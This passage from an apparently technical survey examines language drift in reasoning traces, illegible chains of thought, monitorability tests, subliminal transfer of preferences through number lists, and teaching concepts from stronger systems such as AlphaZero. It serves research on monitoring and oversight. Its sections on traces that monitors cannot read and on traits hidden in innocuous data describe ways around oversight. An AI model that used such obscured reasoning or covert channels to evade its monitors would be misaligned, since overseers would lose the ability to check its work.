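A trait that the target lacks leaves no residual either. It could appear as an unusually short direction in $D_*$, and Wu and Che suggest checking for this in safety-related latents. For a latent about serious requests for harm, their score for direction length was 0.16 in Qwen and between 0.41 and 0.71 in the panel models. But Qwen also scored low (0.09) on a latent about hybrid technologies, so the short direction probably reflects the atlas's poor overall fit to Qwen rather than a missing safeguard.

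## Text whose words no longer carry their usual meaning

A reader model interprets the target's text by the usual meanings of its words. If the target uses a word in a sense of its own, the reader's latents still respond to the usual one, and the description can be wrong even if every latent and label is good. A text can also contain nothing that any other model would recognize as being about a behavior.

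Most of the evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text that many models write before they answer. A trace may include a reason that the answer leaves out. But developers often train these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. That reward doesn't depend on whether the trace is in ordinary English.

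### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $P(z,y \mid x)$ is the probability that a person would respond to prompt $x$ with trace $z$ and answer $y$, and $\pi(z,y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the same response. This is the KL divergence from the previous section, averaged over prompts. Nobody can compute $P$, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown.

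Drift in this sense is large when a model gives very little probability to much of what people would write, even if its output is easy to read. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Drift can be much larger for a model that almost always gives the same clear English response to a prompt, because it gives almost no probability to everything else a person might have written.

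### What the three theorems establish

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. They count any sequence of models as a possible training run if expected reward never falls from one model to the next. For their example, they imagine an ideal model that always gives the best answer, but only after the trace a person would be least likely to write. The $n$-th model in the sequence behaves like the starting model with probability $1/(n+1)$ and like the ideal model otherwise. Expected reward never falls, but the probability of every ordinary trace shrinks toward zero, so drift grows without limit.

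This proves that the reward allows unlimited drift, but not that training causes it. Real training changes a model in small steps and doesn't search for the least human-like trace. Sullivan and Koller themselves cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

The second theorem gives a finite limit on how far a model can move from human language during supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate written examples of traces and answers. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, and the model has to stay within some distance of them because it would imitate them badly if it gave them almost no probability.

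However, this finite limit can still be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the examples. If each token of a 200-token text is half as likely in the examples as in human writing, the ratio is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which kind of training drifts more in practice, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run may drift more. It also offers little protection if the examples themselves have drifted, for instance because an older reasoning model wrote them.

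According to the third theorem, for any limit on drift there is a looser one that allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep traces readable without giving up some performance. That conclusion goes too far, because the theorem can hold even when a model changes only its answers.

Suppose people get a type of question right 90% of the time, whatever trace they write. A model writes exactly the traces that people write but is right with probability $1-q$. Its drift is

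$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-q} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{q},$$

which is 0.14 if the model is right 99% of the time, 0.37 at 99.9% and 1.06 at 99.9999%. Drift rises without limit as the model approaches perfection, although every trace is ordinary English. In this example the theorem only counts the absence of human mistakes as drift.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that if a model kept to human traces on a task that people usually fail, it would have to write wrong reasoning before giving right answers, so the traces would no longer mean what they appear to mean. But the model could instead write correct reasoning that few people would have found, which would count as drift under the definition even if anyone could follow it.

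The better evidence for a trade-off between readability and performance comes from an experiment that Sullivan and Koller cite. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that a penalty for mixing languages made the traces more readable but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller have not yet run their own experiments on this question.

### Drift on tasks that a model can't already do

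One study tested whether RLVR produces more drift than supervised training. The researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with five random seeds for each combination of model and method. They hypothesized that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behavior, and not when training only brings out something it can already do.

They couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and gave the fragments to three small chat models without the math problem. The chat models had to predict the writer's answer, whether or not it was correct. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method.

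The table gives the area between the legibility curves for RLVR and supervised training. A negative value means the RLVR traces were harder to follow. Because the two methods reached different accuracies, Sullivan and Koller also compared versions of the models with similar accuracy.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
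| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to chat models, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility to other runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The top row counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was correct, because the untrained models often gave an answer and then invented new problems. By this measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems before training, and much of its training was learning to stop. Its RLVR traces were as easy to follow as its supervised ones. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their RLVR traces were harder to follow.

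This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen is the only example of a model that could already do the task, and it differs from the other two in many other ways. The legibility test also depends on how early the calculation appears in a trace. In the published examples, the Llama models trained by RLVR restate the facts of a problem at length, so less of the calculation has happened by the time the trace is cut off. That would lower the score even if every word kept its usual meaning. The supervised models had learned to imitate human solutions, which are probably the kind of text that chat models follow best.

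Sullivan and Koller interpret the results for other runs as evidence that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. If so, an analyst couldn't rely on a closely related model to read the target's text, even one with the same starting weights and training data. However, the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that RLVR just made these models worse at completing fragments. Testing how well each run follows its own traces would help to rule this out.

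### The cost of the dog

One example shows how such drift could affect a description. In a word problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 but gives him a 30% discount. The question is how much the grooming costs. The supervised Llama model calculates a $30 discount and answers $70. The RLVR model also answers $70, but it writes in its trace that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and applies the discount to the dog, although the problem never gives a price for the dog. Sullivan and Koller interpret this as a change in what the phrase refers to.

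If a reader interpreted the trace literally, latents for the price of pets would activate. A description based on those latents would report a topic that the model's computation need not have involved, even though the latents and their labels could all be accurate for ordinary English.

In another trace, the same kind of model calculates how many jewels Siobhan has, given that she has 2 fewer than Aaron's 25, and writes "2 - 25 = 23". The numbers follow the word order of "2 fewer than 25". A reader with a latent for arithmetic errors might count this as a mistake, although the answer, 23, is right.

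An analyst can't tell from a single example whether a small model is using words in a new sense or has made a mistake. A supervised Gemma model trained on human solutions also wrote "10 - 15 = 5" on its way to a correct answer. A new meaning would have to be used consistently. If a model wrote "the cost of the dog" for the price of the service in hundreds of problems about groomers and vets, and its answers depended on that reading, an analyst could treat the phrase as one that needs translation.

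### Odd words in deployed models

The traces of large commercial models contain stranger language. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from a trace of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Another commenter cites a finding that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in such traces as in ordinary web text. The word was more common when the model worked on science questions than in tests for scheming, so the vocabulary isn't specific to misbehavior.

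Some of these words have a fairly stable use. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, "watchers" often stood for human overseers, while the meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety organization Apollo Research, the unusual vocabulary increased sharply during training for capabilities, and its meaning varied with context.

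The remedy depends on whether the word's new meaning is consistent. If "watchers" always means overseers, an analyst can use examples from the target's own traces to write a new label for the latent that fires on the word. This won't work for "illusions" if it means something different in each trace, because no single label will be right.

Foreign words are a milder problem. The same forum discussion quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, in which Apollo found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The words were often sensible substitutes for English ones, so a multilingual reader might understand them easily.

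The most detailed developer report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as denser than that of earlier models, full of jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible. Anthropic used other models to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from throughout training and found illegible reasoning in a few training tasks, mostly in long attempts. Mythos 5 usually returned to normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

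The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts at it started out understandable and gradually became incomprehensible. The published extract joins card symbols, column numbers, arrows and skull emojis with hyphens. Some of it looks like shorthand. "Celled" seems to mean that a card occupies one of a few spare places, and the skulls seem to mark dead ends.

At one point the trace uses "THE-NEW-CANCER" for the jack of diamonds, apparently because the card blocks the solution. This passage could easily activate a reader model's latents for disease and death, and the description would then attribute medical or morbid content to a card game. If the present-or-absent marks cover the whole trace, one such word is enough to cause this error.

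### Does the model use the illegible text?

Odd text matters less if the model doesn't use it. According to Sullivan and Koller, Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that removing illegible passages considerably reduced accuracy. They infer that a model can use text that people can't read. But deletion alone is a weak test, because an illegible passage may contain a few ordinary facts or numbers, and the gap left in the trace may confuse the model.

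Some of Jose's other results depended on which company hosted the model. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment on DeepSeek's R1, using Jose's code and a different host, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. In both versions, R1 answered each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o rated how illegible the reasoning traces were.

| Result for R1 | Original host | Second host |
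|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. On the questions with the most illegible original traces, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second host's. Much of the gibberish probably came from the original host setting R1 up badly, rather than from a language the model had learned. Jose replied that he found this "pretty convincing" and that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence.

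He still defends part of the work. In another experiment, he sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found little overall relation between legibility and correctness. He also points out that illegible reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning, even if legible reasoning would help it most. The rerun bears on whether legible traces do better, but it doesn't test whether the illegible parts contribute anything.

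Participants in the forum discussion propose several explanations for o3's unusual wording. The wording may have drifted because nothing kept it stable. The odd words may be useless habits that happened to accompany successful attempts and were never trained away. Later models may have inherited them by learning from o3's traces. A commenter who had worked on the measurements adds that o3's words had already changed in meaning during capabilities training, and that its extreme repetitions came almost entirely from later safety training.

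The participants also disagree about how to interpret models with readable traces. One argues that strange language is not a necessary result of reinforcement learning, because most other model families, including some more capable models, write much closer to ordinary English than o3. Another replies that developers may have trained those models to write readable traces. An analyst can't settle this from the traces without knowing how each company trained its models.

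If "overshadow" is a habit with no function, the reader's latents for shadows and dominance produce false positives, and the analyst can discard them. If the word does have a function, discarding it may leave part of the behavior out of the description. To test this, an analyst could replace the odd words with unrelated ones in some traces and with a suspected translation in others, then let the model finish. If only the unrelated words change its answers, the translation is probably close.

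### Whether other models can follow a trace

A reader may fail to understand a reasoning trace because it uses unfamiliar words or because it leaves out steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates these problems into legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the trace, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the model needed for its answer. Unfamiliar words can make a trace less legible even when its coverage is complete.

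Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models can use the traces of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition math, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave the opening part of each trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and let them finish the problem. If $\mu(x)$ is the small models' average accuracy after seeing the first $x$ percent of a trace, the main score is the average

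$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x)$$

over a grid $X$ of up to 50 such percentages.

| Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy | Rank by usefulness to small models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

More accurate models tended to write less useful traces (correlation −0.39, or −0.37 after correcting for length). Among the most accurate models, GPT-OSS-120B's traces ranked lowest for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking's ranked first and DeepSeek-R1's third. Roytburg and colleagues' summary that traces from the best-performing models rank lowest therefore does not hold for all of those models.

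The ranking hardly depended on which small model read the fragments. It was also similar when Roytburg and colleagues left out every fragment in which the correct answer had already appeared, so the small models weren't only copying answers.

These scores mostly reflect how much of its reasoning a model writes down. A short trace in perfect English scores badly if it skips steps that a small model can't fill in, so GPT-OSS-120B's low rank is weak evidence that its words have changed in meaning. The high ranks of Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are more informative about language, because small models from other developers made good use of their traces, which would be hard to explain if those traces were written in a private language.

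The test is easy in two respects. It includes only problems that all the large models solved, whereas the illegible passages in Anthropic's report came from long attempts at a hard puzzle. Roytburg and colleagues also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because their developers release only summaries of the traces. An analyst who studies such a model reads a rewritten version of the trace, so she may miss drift in the original, along with anything the summary omits.

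### Subliminal learning

Lists of numbers can affect a model in ways you wouldn't expect from reading them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the experimental design and repeat it with open models.

1. An instruction tells a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats.
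2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student model learns to imitate the remaining responses, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student sometimes names the teacher's animal much more often than before, and may add remarks like "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same weights.

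A short calculation for an idealized case suggests why the starting weights matter. Let $L$ be a loss that is lower the more a model likes cats, and $g$ its gradient at the shared starting weights. One small training step of size $\eta$ toward liking cats changes the teacher's weights by $-\eta g$. This also changes its outputs on number lists slightly, by about $-\eta Jg$, where the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs respond to each weight. The student then takes a small step to bring its own outputs on the lists closer to the teacher's. For squared error, its weights change by $-c\,\eta J^{\top}Jg$ with some positive $c$, so its loss on liking cats changes by about

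$$-c\,\eta\,g^{\top}J^{\top}Jg = -c\,\eta\,\|Jg\|^2.$$

This change is minus a square, so it is never positive. Copying the teacher's number lists therefore moves the student toward liking cats or leaves it where it was, even though the lists have nothing to do with animals. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$ and a different $g$, so its change is no longer minus a square and can be positive or negative.

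The calculation guarantees the direction of the effect, but not that the effect will be large enough to notice. It also assumes that the teacher got its preference from training, while in these experiments the preference came from an instruction.

Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. They mostly trained students with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weight matrices $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

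$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits the complexity of the correction $BA$, and $\alpha$ scales it. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead. This may not be enough to call the effect a LoRA artifact, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found it.

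The student's system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) also had to be similar in training and testing. The table shows the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned wolves, at the best rank for each combination. Before training, the share was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
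| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

A student trained as "ChatGPT" mentioned wolves in nearly every answer when addressed by that name and in at most 1% of answers when addressed as Qwen. In students trained under the default prompt, Nief and colleagues found that switching off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" alone mostly removed the preference. An analyst who collects a student's answers under the wrong system prompt could therefore miss the trait completely, however good her reader is.

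### What a different reader could detect in the numbers

If someone has only the teacher's number lists, the signal must be in the choice of numbers. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, which found that the preference passes through the places where the teacher and the student would choose different tokens. When the researchers excluded those places from training, the preference no longer transferred.

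A reader from another model family could notice a change in the numbers themselves. As an invented example, suppose the instruction about cats raises the share of numbers that end in 7 from 10% to 11%, and each list contains ten numbers. The share of lists with at least one such number then rises from

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65.1\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.89^{10} \approx 68.8\%.$$

If the reader had a latent for numbers ending in 7, that 3.7-point difference would pass the 3-point cutoff in the toolkit described earlier, and the description would correctly state that the teacher writes more of these numbers.

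The reader's description of the lists would not mention cats. A wider dictionary or better labels wouldn't help, because the connection between sevens and cats would exist only in the weights that the teacher and the student share, not in anything the reader learned about numbers or animals. In the theory section's terms, the lists may give one model usable information about the preference for cats and give another almost none.

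If the analyst has the teacher's starting model, she can train one copy on the suspicious lists and another on ordinary ones, ask both the same open-ended questions, and pass their answers through her reader. A preference she couldn't detect in the numbers might then appear in plain English. She would have to try several ranks and system prompts, and a negative result would mean little, since some preferences don't pass between models even under favorable conditions.

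## Concepts of stronger systems and attempts to teach them

The models analysts most want to describe are often more capable than any model with a published dictionary. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, used Llama 3.3 70B to read GPT-5's answers. A weaker reader may lack a distinction that the target relies on. But a larger reader isn't always better, since Llama-3.1-70B explained the latents of Llama-3.1-8B less well than the 8B model did. Researchers have therefore tried to teach readers, both people and models, concepts they lack. Much of this work uses chess, where engines outplay every human and can evaluate moves.

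### Searching AlphaZero for concepts

AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, it represents many of the concepts that human players use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that simple models can predict these concepts from its activations.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study first released in 2023, looked for concepts that people don't have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so for each position they took the continuation it preferred and a worse one that it had also considered. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$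 moves of each, they look for

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The concept does not have to be named in advance, but it must be at least as present in the better continuation as in the worse one at every step. Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of $v$ keeps most of its entries at zero. As written, a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality. It also adds worse continuations that branch off a few moves later, which rules out many directions that fit by accident.

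To favor advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They searched two late layers where activations from AlphaZero's own games spanned more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games. In one layer, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

### Filtering for concepts that are new and teachable

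Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn them. They collected positions that exemplify each concept. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

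Students learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But they also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was general chess skill rather than the concept itself.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to their rule for choosing students, so it doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. The study also can't show how many concepts people would fail to learn, because it discarded any concept the student didn't learn, and the grandmasters never saw the ones most likely to be beyond them. The student was also unusually well matched to the teacher, since it was an earlier version of the same model.

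For the remaining concepts, they measured novelty. Let $u_1^h, \dots, u_k^h$ be $k$ main directions of AlphaZero's activations on human games, and $u_1^a, \dots, u_k^a$ the same for its own games. The score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2.$$

Each part measures how much of the concept remains after the best reconstruction from one set of directions. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better for every $k$ they tried. This filter removed another 27.1%. Less than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters.

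The novelty test is fairly lenient. If human games leave 11% of a vector unexplained and AlphaZero's games leave 10%, the concept counts as new, even though human games explain 89% of it. The test also measures what appears in grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero represents them, rather than what grandmasters know. A grandmaster might know an idea well but seldom get a chance to play it.

### What four grandmasters learned

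Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They solved one set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved a new set for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept.

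| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because any whole-number scores that fit this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

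It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. The researchers controlled for a similar effect in the student networks by training some on random positions, but they had no grandmasters study random positions for comparison. A grandmaster can also know the relevant idea but miss the move by miscalculating a position ten moves later.

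One puzzle shows how hard the concepts are to describe. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is then better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and called one of the ideas "not natural".

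Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical motifs to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive goals, and they admit that this description may not capture it fully. It would be far too broad as a label, because it would fit a great deal of good chess. Even so, the direction it describes helped to select positions from which a grandmaster apparently learned something.

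People have also learned from stronger systems outside the laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues which found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. The Go study involved many more players than the chess study, but it had no controlled comparison, so it is harder to tell which concepts the players learned.

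### The case for new words

The missing names fit the argument of *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) that people need new words for machine concepts, and machines need new words for human ones. The paper assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, a difference that familiar words hide. If researchers find a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it works like human sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, reminds them to check whether it does.

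They also argue that words have a useful level of detail. A complete account of a network's computations is too detailed to reuse, and a list of its outputs gives too little information about new cases. A word that survives in a language has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative, and speakers can combine it with other words. Chess players already use "fork" and "pin" this way.

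Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim respond to the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They argue that systems with superhuman abilities will widen it, because people by definition can't yet do what those systems do. But a superhuman ability doesn't always require a concept that people lack. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person without having such a concept, and Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as one possible source of superhuman play. The convergence between models described earlier doesn't settle whether the gap will close either, because two models could agree with each other and still differ from people.

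Another objection is that existing words are enough, since a longer description can always replace a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this and answer that long descriptions are cumbersome. Without the word "house", speakers would have to explain the idea every time and couldn't form "houseboat". If so, new words are mainly a convenience for concepts that someone can already describe. They are essential only for concepts that nobody can describe, and introducing a word doesn't by itself explain those concepts.

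Some critics prefer a complete map of a model's features and circuits, or an exact mechanical account with no abstraction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that such accounts may not scale to large models, and that scientists have mapped every neural connection of the worm *C. elegans* without being able to explain its behavior in a meaningful way. These are good reasons to want abstractions, but they don't show that the best abstractions are words.

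### Training a word while the model stays fixed

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers added a token for the new word and trained only its embedding.

1. Take a question and add a request such as "Give me a ~foo answer", where "~foo" is the new word.
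2. Pair it with an answer $y^+$ that shows the intended concept and an ordinary answer $y^-$ that does not.
3. Adjust the word's embedding until the model prefers answers like $y^+$.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Put its explanation in place of the word in new requests, and measure whether the behavior returns.

They call the last step plug-in evaluation. For training, they use a loss that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) write out in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. If $r(y)$ is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability now and its probability before training, the loss is

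$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+)-r(y^-)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r(y^+)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The left part rewards the model for favoring the answer with the concept over the ordinary one, and the right part rewards it for making the answer with the concept more probable outright.

The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, with 700 questions for training and 100 for testing. The table shows how far each kind of request moved the model from its normal behavior toward the training examples. A score of 100% matches the examples, and a higher score exceeds them. For the explanations in the middle column, Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers to 12 questions about each word into an instruction.

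| Concept | New word | Model's explanation | Model's first synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
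| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The new words worked well except for long answers, and on average the explanations worked nearly as well, even though training never included a description of any concept. For example, Gemma's explanation of the wrong-answer concept was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

But an explanation can pass plug-in evaluation even when it describes different behavior from the training examples. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors and other flaws. The condensed explanation is an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, refuse to engage fully, or make spelling mistakes. These replies are certainly wrong, and they scored higher than the examples, but an analyst who read this explanation would expect gibberish instead of false statements.

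The explanations may also come partly from Gemini's analysis of Gemma's writing. Gemini received Gemma's answers to the questionnaire, which sometimes displayed the behavior as well as describing it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have detected how often Gemma used the word. To that extent, the explanation is Gemini's description of Gemma's text and isn't evidence of Gemma's self-knowledge.

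Every concept in the table already has an English name, and the training examples came from plain instructions. Park and colleagues compared new words with ordinary instructions on Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers cut the average length from 303 words to 53, and an instruction cut it to 55. A new word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of the gap, compared with 86% for an instruction. When they used both new words together, the figure for child-friendliness fell to 23%, which counts against the claim that new words combine freely. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues got better combinations after training with more varied phrasing.

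Because the model's weights stay fixed, a new word can only elicit abilities the model already has. For Mistral 7B, the word consists of 4,096 numbers, far too few to teach it a subject. Neologism learning can therefore name a concept that the reader represents but has no word for. If the reader doesn't represent the concept, someone has to change its weights, as Schut and colleagues did with their student networks, or use a different reader. Wu and Che extended the description differently, by adding latents from a residual dictionary, but those latents still need labels.

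### Words that only models understand

While testing the word for single-sentence answers, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among the synonyms. Although "lack" seemed unrelated to brevity, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to the one-sentence examples. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed the main ingredients and added "Repeat." The effect was even stronger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

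The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Not every odd word has this effect. Gemma also offered "record" as a synonym, but asking for a "record answer" left the length unchanged at 42.8 sentences. The claim that people don't share the meaning rests on the researchers' own sense of English. A person who is asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that it should leave things out. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the result doesn't show that models from other companies would react the same way.

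Machine-only synonyms are a risk for any description that uses labels written by language models. Suppose one model labels a latent "lack" because it fires on terse answers, and another model tests the label by using it to predict where the latent fires. If both models associate "lack" with brevity, the label gets a high score, but an analyst who reads it concludes that the target model writes about shortages. Automatic tests can't detect this error if the testing model shares the unusual meaning, so people need to check at least some of the labels.

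Models sometimes invent words as well. When Park and colleagues prompted Mistral about its word for child-friendly answers, it occasionally produced "Poornessily", which it defined as making things easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that this was a failed attempt to write the new word, because the model had never seen that word in an answer. This explanation assumes less than the idea that the model has a private language, and is probably better.

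### A word for what a stronger model finds probable

One of the trained words is closer to a concept without an English name. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained Gemma on three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. They called the last kind "likely", and an answer qualified if its average log probability per byte under Gemini was at least 0.03 higher than the reference answer's. A difference of 0.03 makes each byte about 3% more probable on average. For comparison, they gave Gemma five examples of each kind of answer instead of a trained word.

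| Requested | Likely answers, with five examples | Likely answers, with new words | Short answers, with new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 28% | 67% | 63% |
| Short | 52% | 72% | 74% |
| Numerical | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Numerical and likely | 11% | 24% | 4% |
| Short, numerical and likely | 24% | 67% | 39% |

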